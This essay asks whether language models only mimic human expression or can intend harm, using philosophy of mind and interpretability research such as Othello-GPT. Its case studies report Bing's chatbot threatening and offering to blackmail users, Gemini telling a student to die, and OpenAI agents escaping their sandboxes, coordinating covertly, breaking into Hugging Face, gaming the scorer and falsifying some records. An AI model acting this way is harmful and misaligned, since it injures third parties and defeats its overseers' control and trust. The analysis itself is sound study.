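# Whether language models only mimic human expression, and whether they can intend harm

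## How a language model comes to write something harmful

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and writes by repeatedly choosing one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Their developers train them mostly on text that people wrote, which includes many threats, lies and boasts, as well as manuals for breaking into computers. Observers disagree about what is happening when a model produces a threat. Some hold that the model copies the form of human expression without what normally lies behind it, a claim known as mere mimicry. Others think that some models now pursue goals in a way that counts as intention, regardless of where they learned to do so.

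The disagreement matters in practice because blame and much of criminal law depend on what somebody meant to do. Judging either view requires some knowledge of how a language model produces text.

### Choosing the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. "Village" may be a single token and "warlord" two. The network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often around 100,000 of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

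p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely.

The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pre-training, the first stage of training, sets them by having the network predict a very large body of mostly human text. At each position, the network gives a probability p to the token that actually came next. The training procedure computes a penalty, −log p, which is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. It then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a network cannot get good at this by learning which words tend to occur together. They give the example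 of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that David wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a network has to model what both characters believe and want.

Suppose now that a user asks for a short story in which a warlord threatens a village. The story has reached the words "Open the gate, or I will". The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number, and adds the token in whose stretch the number falls. This is sampling. With invented probabilities, three steps might go like this:

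| Text so far ends with | Probabilities for the next token | Number drawn | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| or I will | burn 0.46, kill 0.22, take 0.12, return 0.05, all others 0.15 | 0.31 | burn |
| or I will burn | your 0.48, this 0.27, the 0.14, all others 0.11 | 0.62 | this |
| or I will burn this | village 0.58, place 0.21, town 0.09, all others 0.12 | 0.17 | village |

The chance of getting exactly these three tokens was 0.46 × 0.27 × 0.58, or about 7 in 100. On another run, the model might have the warlord promise to return at dawn. Halving the temperature would square the ratio between any two of the probabilities, so "burn" would go from about twice as likely as "kill" to more than four times as likely.

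The model draws the next word at random, using probabilities that depend on the preceding text. "Burn" has a high probability here because the text so far shows a villain in the middle of making a threat. If a priest were at the gate instead, the probability would be different. The user asked for this threat, and no reader would think it was aimed at anyone outside the story.

### The assistant and the product

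After pre-training, a network continues whatever document it is given. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the network continue the assistant's part. Post-training then rewards some responses over others, which turns the predictor into an assistant or agent. Marks and colleagues describe how developers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and make inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

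Post-training lowers the probability of harmful responses, but seldom to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pre-trained network would answer a rude message with a threat once in 1,000 times, and that post-training cuts this to once in 10 million. If users send 100 million rude messages, about ten will still get a threat in reply.

People who talk about "the AI" may mean any of three things. The network is the trained set of parameters that turns text into probabilities. The assistant character, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is the persona whose words the network produces in a conversation. The deployed product is what a customer uses, which includes the network, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, any tools it can call, and rules on matters such as conversation length. Marks and colleagues separate the character from the network partly because they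 think it makes more sense to talk about the character's beliefs and goals than the network's.

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave selected users a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its confidential rules. He posted a screenshot on Twitter and five days later asked the chatbot what it knew about him. It correctly listed his public details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". In another conversation it told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", added that it could expose and ruin him, and then deleted the messages. Von Hagen told TIME that he did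 not feel at risk because the chatbot could do so little.

Microsoft offered two causes in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the service's first week. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. The second cause is consistent with sampling, because the model continues a hostile exchange as it would any other text, and hostile remarks tend to draw hostile replies. It fits von Hagen's case less well. According to TIME, he had only asked what the chatbot knew, and the reply suited his circumstances, because he really had exposed its rules. Bing could search the web while it answered, which is probably how his exploit got into the text the network was continuing.

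Google's Gemini later did the same as Bing. In November 2024 it told Vidhay Reddy, a Michigan college student, to "Please, die" during a homework session on how older people earn money after retirement. In *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses". But Reddy found the message terrifyingly targeted.

### When the text operates tools

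Bing's threats were words for someone to read, but a language model can also be connected to tools so that its text runs programs, sends messages or changes files. Such a system is called an agent. Post-training teaches the network to write requests in a fixed format, such as the name of a program and the file it should open. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out these requests and adds the results to the text, and the network continues from there. The network still produces only tokens, but when it writes a correct command to delete a file, the harness deletes a real file, which does not happen when a character in a story deletes one.

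Developers also train current models to write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they act. During tests, the models' commands normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what the commands can affect.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and that it had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent had to attack a practice target and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two members of that evaluation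 group and a colleague from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices. This was probably impossible for many targets. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Agents that got stuck looked for workarounds. They found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they reached the internet through flaws in the same store. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents using the store as a message board, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked login details and previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers, obtain some internal data and download four private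 code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The first explanations were fairly reassuring. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and believed that they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had ruled out malicious intent, although OpenAI's 21 July post does not mention malice. Fortune also suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

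The agents' notes, which became public in August, contradict that last suggestion. One reads, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were exceeding their authorisation. It often found such signs, and it found no agent concluding that the break-in was part of its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused, one with the note "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part.

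METR also revised the account of the agents' aims. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would check how they had obtained them. Most were trying to learn from Hugging Face how the scoring worked. METR had an AI system classify the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled this as the main motive for about 60 and the search for solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30, but METR did not have time to check the labels closely. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents also falsified small parts of their own records while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. Attempts to hide from people were rare and weak. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained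 its flag.

OpenAI concluded that four patterns contributed to the break-in: reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend), persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a piece of software got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely. The break-in may therefore have origins in what training rewarded as well as in the text that people wrote.

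The model's behavior also depended on the product built around the network. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to break into outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the system prompt and harness of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

The same token-by-token process produced the agents' notes, the warlord's threat and Bing's message to Lazar. The notes resemble a confession, but the warlord also announces what he is about to do, and he is fictional, so such an announcement is not enough to show that someone intends the act. Hugging Face and the servers, however, are real. In all three cases the words or acts resemble those of a person who means harm, which raises the question of whether anything in them intends harm.

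## What people mean by saying that a model only mimics

People often say that language models don't intend anything, because they only mimic people. Someone who says this could be making any of at least five claims.

| Claim | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Origin | The model writes as it does because developers trained it to reproduce human text. |
| Mechanism | The model stores and recombines pieces of text without modelling what the text is about. |
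| Meaning | The model handles the forms of words and understands nothing. |
| Role play | The model acts a part, and any aims in its words belong to the part. |
| Sincerity | The model produces expressions of anger or malice without being in the state they express. |

One of these claims can be true of a speaker when another is false. An actor may understand every word of an angry speech without feeling any anger. A tourist who asks for the bill by reading from a phrase book may sincerely want it, even if he doesn't understand the words. Only some of the claims would rule out an intention to harm.

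### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known argument that models only mimic. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) The paper is about the risks of building ever larger models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from the web. It compares models to parrots to explain why people mistake their output for communication.

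Bender and colleagues argue that when people talk, each has something to convey and keeps track of what the other knows and believes. Readers similarly form a rough picture of a writer they have never met and use it to interpret the words, and they do this by habit, whatever produced the text. On their account, a language pairs forms with meanings, but a model's training data contain only the forms. The data never included "sharing thoughts with a listener", so the model's text cannot come from an intention to communicate, or from any model of the world or the reader. Readers supply any meaning they find in it. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

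They did not think this made models harmless. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them", although nobody had meant a threat. They worried that such text enters conversations without anyone being accountable for it.

The argument infers the meaning claim from the origin claim. It also bears on sincerity, since a system that intends to communicate nothing cannot mean a threat. Whether it supports the mechanism claim depends on how one reads the sentence about stitching. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that the sentence may describe only the task, which is to produce tokens according to how they combine in the training text. Nobody disputes that models do this. It may instead describe the method, which would be to draw at random from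 a stored table of combinations. The argument gives little support to this second reading, because its premise is about the training data and not what a network does with them.

The same gap weakens the argument for the meaning claim. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared when GPT-3 was a leading model, before post-training had turned such networks into assistants for the general public. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that worries about training data do not show that the pre-training objective limits what the finished system can do. Bender and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They wrote in a note that steering a model towards certain styles or topics does not give it communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system or its operator is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A defender of the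 meaning claim could say that post-training is only a more elaborate kind of steering.

If the meaning claim were completely true, models could not intend harm, because an intention has to be about something. But partial understanding might be enough. A burglar can intend to disable an alarm without knowing how it works. Philosophers have tested the claim with thought experiments such as the Chinese room, and researchers now look inside networks for states that represent things in the world.

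### Learning by copying

The origin claim is true of pre-training, and hardly anyone denies it. But it leaves out post-training, which also rewards behavior. Even if a model had learned everything by copying, that would not show that it cannot mean what it writes.

A small boy picks up "I'll hit you" from his older brother. At first he may only be repeating a sound that gets a reaction, but a year later he says it to get a toy back, and he means it. An apprentice locksmith spends months copying his master's hand movements. If he then uses them to break into a neighbour's house at night, nobody will accept as an excuse that he learned them by imitation. To find out what the boy and the apprentice have learned, we have to see whether they can adapt it to new situations and use it for their own purposes.

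The philosopher Ned Block took a similar view of machines in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that if engineers built one that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own no matter how much their parents did to produce it.

The boy and the apprentice show that copied behaviour can be meant, but not that a model means anything. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, stresses that an infant acquires language by dealing with other people in a shared world, while a network receives only text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that this text differs in kind from what a child hears and contains far more words. The boy also had a goal, getting the toy, before he learned to threaten anyone by imitation, whereas a network starts pre-training with no goals.

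The origin claim does weaken one kind of evidence, a model's statements about its own mind. Human writing often describes feelings and plans, so a model trained on it will produce such descriptions whether or not it has any feelings or plans. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, therefore gives these statements little weight. He cites a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine in its offices. It claimed that it had visited an address in person and would make deliveries in "a blue blazer and a red tie". For the same reason, a model's confession of malice would prove little unless its conduct matched.

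### Block's lookup-table machine

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) formulates a modern version of the mechanism claim, the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", and argues against it. According to this hypothesis, facts about which tokens occur together, and similar surface patterns, can ultimately explain everything a model does.

Something like this would be true of a machine Block described. A team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user replies with C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

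Such a machine could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Likewise, if it makes a threat, one of the programmers wrote the threat for that point in the conversation, and the machine intends nothing by it. If the mechanism claim were true in this literal form, it would rule out an intention to harm on any view that takes inner workings into account. Some philosophers doubt that inner workings matter here. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami replies to Block that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its processes.

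No real model is a table of this kind, because the table would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 20 tokens make only a sentence or so.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. Block guessed, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words. Even that list would not fit in a model with 8 billion parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits, so Block's list would have some 35,000 sentences for every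 bit. Developers trained one model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for every bit it can hold.

Models memorise some passages word for word. But when Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than they could store, the models began to retain less about particular passages and learn general patterns they could reuse.

### Whether compression rescues the claim

A defender of the mechanism claim can concede that a model doesn't store the table itself and say that it stores a compressed version. The writer Ted Chiang has compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web. Block anticipated this reply. His programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a tree, where those with the same opening share a branch, and he thought they might find many more such tricks without making the machine any smarter.

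That is true of some kinds of compression. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries. Removing duplicates such as 4 × 3 and 3 × 4 cuts it to 78, but the shorter table still has no answer for 13 × 12. Replacing the table with the method of long multiplication also saves space. A machine that uses this method can calculate that 13 × 12 is 156 instead of looking up a stored answer.

Block explains in a note that the machine is stupid because its processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because people wrote its replies. It would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it. He thinks intelligence requires richer processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles to learn and solve problems, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what the richness consists in. A compressed store of rules therefore escapes his objection to the extent that using the rules involves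 such processing.

There is evidence that models can sometimes handle cases that were missing from their training. Yetman cites a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time after researchers had withheld a quarter of the possible games from its training. Sceptics can still argue that models fill in gaps between familiar examples and fail on truly new ones. Millière and Buckner take this view seriously, because small changes in the wording of a task have sometimes made a model's performance collapse. The view is harder to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face using security flaws that nobody had known about. They cannot have copied a description of those flaws, although they had surely learned from descriptions of similar ones.

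A program can follow rules and still not represent what its text is about. Yetman describes a translation program that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. Given the new word "kitty", it finds that the pairs match those of "kitten" and answers *chaton*. Yetman argues that such a program already represents features of its input. But these are features of spelling, and nothing in the program represents cats. Showing that a model is not a lookup table therefore refutes only half of the mechanism claim. Testing the other half, that the model does not represent what the text is about, requires evidence about its internal states.

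The point about compression does not apply to another of Block's examples, in which a robot's computer contains a complete theory of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would say next. The robot does not use a lookup table, and its processing can be as rich as one likes. Block suspected that it would simulate your thoughts without thinking them, though he conceded that his argument for this was incomplete. If he was right, a network could have an excellent model of an angry man without being angry.

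### Acting a part and meaning it

This is close to the role-play claim. In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing characters, so that people can use words like "wants" and "believes" without taking them literally. They were cautious about what underlies the characters. Shevlin builds a stronger view from their proposal, that the model has no mental states at all, and then raises a problem for it. When an actor plays a furious man, the actor's intention to seem furious explains the performance. If a model has no intentions, something else has to explain why its character behaves so consistently.

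People who say that a model only mimics may mean that its training text explains what it writes. Shevlin compares this explanation to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can make sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits networks that have only been pre-trained, which drift from voice to voice, but is less convincing for assistants that keep a stable character while they search the web and work with other programs. Evidence that a model's aims change completely with each role it is given would support the claim, and evidence that some aim persists across all its roles would weaken it.

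Even if the role-play claim is true, it does not always rule out harm or the intention to cause it. An actor who plays a burglar on stage steals nothing, but if he picks the lock of a real house while staying in character, he is still breaking in.

The sincerity claim covers two states, because a threat can express both anger and an intention to carry out the threat. Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental states, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which depend mostly on patterns of behaviour. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on tasks that others solve by picturing an object rotating. Nobody concludes from their performance that they must have images, so imagery is deep. Shevlin thinks that pain and emotion may be deep as well, and that language models probably lack them, while belief and desire are shallower and so easier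 to ascribe. If he is right, the sincerity claim is probably true of anger. That would not rule out an intention to harm, since a person can intend harm without anger, as a hired burglar may feel nothing towards the family he robs.

An empty threat also doesn't show that the speaker meant no harm. A mugger with a toy gun doesn't intend to shoot, but he does intend to frighten his victim. To clear a chatbot completely of intending harm, one would have to show that it was not trying to affect the reader at all.

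In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) is willing to ascribe beliefs to a chatbot if doing so helps to predict its replies. When he questioned ChatGPT about Balzac's wedding, he thought one could have predicted its answers only by supposing it believed the wedding took place in Berdychiv. But he sees no reason to ascribe a wish to inform, warn or persuade anybody, because a chatbot has no needs that this would serve. The only desire he ascribes to it is to play a "chat game" of producing replies that count as cooperative by human standards. On this view, a chatbot that writes a threat is making a move in the game and isn't threatening anybody.

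Frankish then asks why we should not treat people's talk as a game too. He answers that people's words are tied to much other behaviour, which makes sense only if they have many more desires. The chat game has no moves outside language, but an agent that runs programs and changes files also acts outside language, so his argument does not apply to agents without further work.

### Where the positions stand

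Shevlin groups the views about AI minds into three frameworks, according to how they answer two questions.

| Framework | Do models have mental states? | Is it appropriate to describe them as if they did? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere role players | No | Yes, in the way people talk about characters in fiction |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Perhaps a few, in some degree | Yes |

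Bender and colleagues fit the first row, as does anyone who fully accepts the mechanism or meaning claim. Frankish barely fits the last row, because the chatbot he describes has many beliefs but only one desire. The origin claim is compatible with all three rows, so accepting it doesn't settle which row is right.

Shevlin rejects one quick argument for the first row, which is that next-token prediction explains everything a model does, so beliefs and goals aren't needed to explain it. We can explain how people sense temperature by the firing rates of nerve cells, and they are still checking whether it is too hot or too cold. An explanation at one level doesn't rule out an explanation at another. He leans towards the last row, but he sets aside whether a model's states are really about anything, so he does not answer someone who holds the meaning claim.

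The warlord's threat is the easiest of the three cases. The user asked for a villain and the model wrote one, so the role-play claim is true, and it is enough to show that the model did not intend harm. The other claims make no difference, because a human novelist who understood every word of the scene would not intend to harm anyone either.

Bing told Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him, though nobody had asked it to play a villain. The origin claim fits this case, since people have written many hostile replies that a model could copy. The sincerity claim is probably true as well, at least of anger. A lookup table fixed before the chatbot's release could not have included Marvin von Hagen's exploit, though a web search could have supplied it. It remains open whether anything in the system was trying to frighten the two men in the way the mugger tries to frighten his victim, though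 Frankish's argument implies that nothing was.

The sincerity claim hardly matters to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents' notes dealt with authorisation and scoring, and the attack did not depend on anger. Role play offers little excuse, because the servers were real even if the agents were playing hackers. The parrot comparison also fits the agents badly. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own utterances, and these agents used their own and one another's notes to decide what to do next. But if the meaning claim is right, and nothing in the network stood for Hugging Face or its servers, the agents could not have intended to break into them.

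## Whether a model understands what it writes

Intending harm requires representations, which are internal states that stand for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. A falling roof tile can kill a pedestrian but cannot aim at one, because nothing in the tile represents pedestrians. If a language model has no representations, it cannot intend harm either, however threatening its sentences are.

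Two well-known thought experiments suggest that a machine that works only with symbols has no representations of the world.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle described the Chinese room in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters, none of which he could read, and a rulebook in English. People outside push in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes, follows the rules and pushes out other shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he has no idea what anyone is talking about. His argument runs as follows:

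1. In the room, Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. The same goes for any other program, because a program only specifies what to do with symbols according to their shape.

Searle thought that some machines can understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He held that the brain's biology does something that running a program does not. His argument allows the rulebook to be as complicated as one likes, rather than a simple list of replies like the table in Block's machine, so pointing out that language models use general rules does not answer him.

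The usual reply is that Searle would not understand Chinese, but that this shows nothing about the program, because he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the characters. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese by itself, any more than they expect a single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain to. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics think his head would then hold two sets of states, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the English-speaking Searle might not know what the Chinese set represents.

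Searle would also be in a strange position if he did the work of a real language model by hand. A network with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one a second, without sleep, a single token would take him

(16 × 10⁹ seconds) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 500 years

Someone carrying out that calculation is a poor judge of whether the whole process understands anything. The last step of the argument is also doubtful, because a nerve cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, yet brains made of such cells understand Chinese. Searle thought that biology makes the difference, but he did not explain how.

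### The octopus test

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about language models. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to pass for one of the islanders in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not understand what the catapult was or predict how it would work.

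Bender and Koller started from the same premise as the later parrot paper, that meaning links words to something outside language. They added that nobody can learn this link from words alone, so neither the octopus nor a network that receives only text can learn what the words mean.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein question whether words alone are too little to learn meaning from. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see from the patterns they can observe, and a clever enough octopus could likewise form hypotheses about what sort of world produces such messages, especially if it had something like Wikipedia to read. They do not claim that it would succeed, and they find it unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult. But they cite a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes.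 The networks were given only the sequences, yet their internal states came to encode how likely each hidden state of the process was.

Some philosophers are stricter and say that a state can represent cats only if cats cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats do cause a network's states, through people who write about cats. They also doubt that a thing must cause the states that represent it. For example, a barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both.

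The comparison with the octopus also fits fewer and fewer systems. The octopus has no contact with the catapult it writes about, but many current models take in images, and agents get results back when they act. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face sent commands to its servers and read what came back.

### A board inside a network

Researchers can test whether a network trained on symbols learns what they stand for. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, whose legal moves in unfamiliar games counted against the lookup-table view. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

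In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list such as F5 D6 C3, with the 60 squares represented by arbitrary symbols. The training data did not describe the board or the colours of the discs. The move the network ranked highest was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. These figures don't measure how good the moves were.

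To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that receives only the network's internal activity and learns to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe when given the activity of a network with random parameters.

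A good probe does not prove that the network uses the information. The activity might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and how to work out the board from that record. So the researchers also altered the activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network continue. Different moves are legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, which the network could not have memorised.

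*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with an animal that cannot see your Othello board but calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. If you then found two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your game, you would conclude that the animal was keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues did the equivalent of moving a seed when they altered the model's internal representation of the board, and the model's next move changed.

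Later work strengthened the case. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network's record of the board was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. It marks each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white, and adding a suitable list of numbers to the network's activity is enough to change it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They recovered the board layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

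Othello is much simpler than ordinary language, but there is related evidence from models that write ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku turned particular inputs into outputs. Before the model wrote a line of verse, features for possible rhyme words at the end of the line were already active. So the model can prepare for later words even though it produces one token at a time. Many of the same features were active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese. In 2026 another group trained language models to take in a network's internal activity and answer questions about it in plain language.

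### Five conditions on representation

Smoke carries information about fire but has no thoughts about it. Philosophers disagree about what a state needs, besides carrying information, to count as a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from the main theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
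| Information | The state varies reliably with what it stands for. | Probes can read the Othello board from the network's activity. |
| Causal power | The state affects what the system does. | Changing the recorded board changes the predicted moves. |
| Familiar reasoning | The states interact roughly as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. | Networks apply what they have learned to new cases. |
| Structure | Relations among the states mirror relations among the things. | Text-only models place colour words in patterns that resemble human judgements of similarity. |
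| Selection | Something like evolution favoured the state for the job it does. | Training keeps parameters that reduce errors of prediction. |

The last condition provides an answer to the objection that developers train a network only to predict words. Toads have visual cells that respond to small, dark, moving things. On this kind of theory, the cells represent such things because toads with these cells caught more flies. Evolution selected for survival, and tracking flies helped toads survive. Likewise, training rewards prediction, and a network that tracks the facts in a physics textbook will predict its next word better.

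The evidence is most mixed on the condition about reasoning. In one experiment, a small network learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It first memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. After much more training, it developed a general method equivalent to moving around a circle, then lost what it had memorised.

Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few principles, to get from the board to its moves. This weakens the claim that it understands the game, but not the claim that it represents the board, since the rules take the position of the discs as their input. A study by Vafa and colleagues in the same year is stronger evidence against understanding. They trained models on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models' directions were nearly always valid, but the street map they implied was incoherent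 and included streets that could not exist. A model can evidently do well on ordinary journeys without an accurate map of the city.

Goldstein and Levinstein also note that GPT-4o and similar models failed on simple variants of Cheryl's birthday, a logic puzzle about what two people can work out from each other's ignorance. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models reason much better, so the result is little guide to what models can solve now. But it shows why a correct answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence of understanding. Millière and Buckner recommend new test items and careful controls for this reason. They add that failures can mislead too, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

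Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is "quite strong evidence" that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have desires and plans. They allow that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Their conclusion seems right as long as it does not imply that the representations are accurate or complete.

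They also concede that Othello is a special case, because its rules work rather like a grammar, permitting some moves and forbidding others. An internal record of discs is also very different from a representation of a person or an injury. Evidence from larger models bears more directly on harm. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found features for particular entities, errors in computer code and deceptive behaviour, and they could change the model's output by adjusting such features. The agents that attacked Hugging Face distinguished in their notes between the server they were allowed to attack and the company's own, and some refused to go on because of that difference. This is hard to explain if nothing in the network represented either server. The meaning claim therefore gives little support to the view that models cannot intend harm.

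### Whether the words mean anything

Whether a model has representations is a separate question from whether its sentences have meaning. Someone who knows no French can read a French sentence aloud. They have beliefs, but we can still ask whether the sentence means anything when they say it.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a model's sentences mean nothing. Their argument has two premises:

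1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.

To support the claim that meaning needs intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners would take her words in the sense that makes them true. Her intention to speak of the animal seems to settle what she said. They think this applies to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, so a speaker's intentions have to settle which English she is speaking.

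These intentions can be modest. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing this concept leads her to say "bat". She does not have to make a decision about the word.

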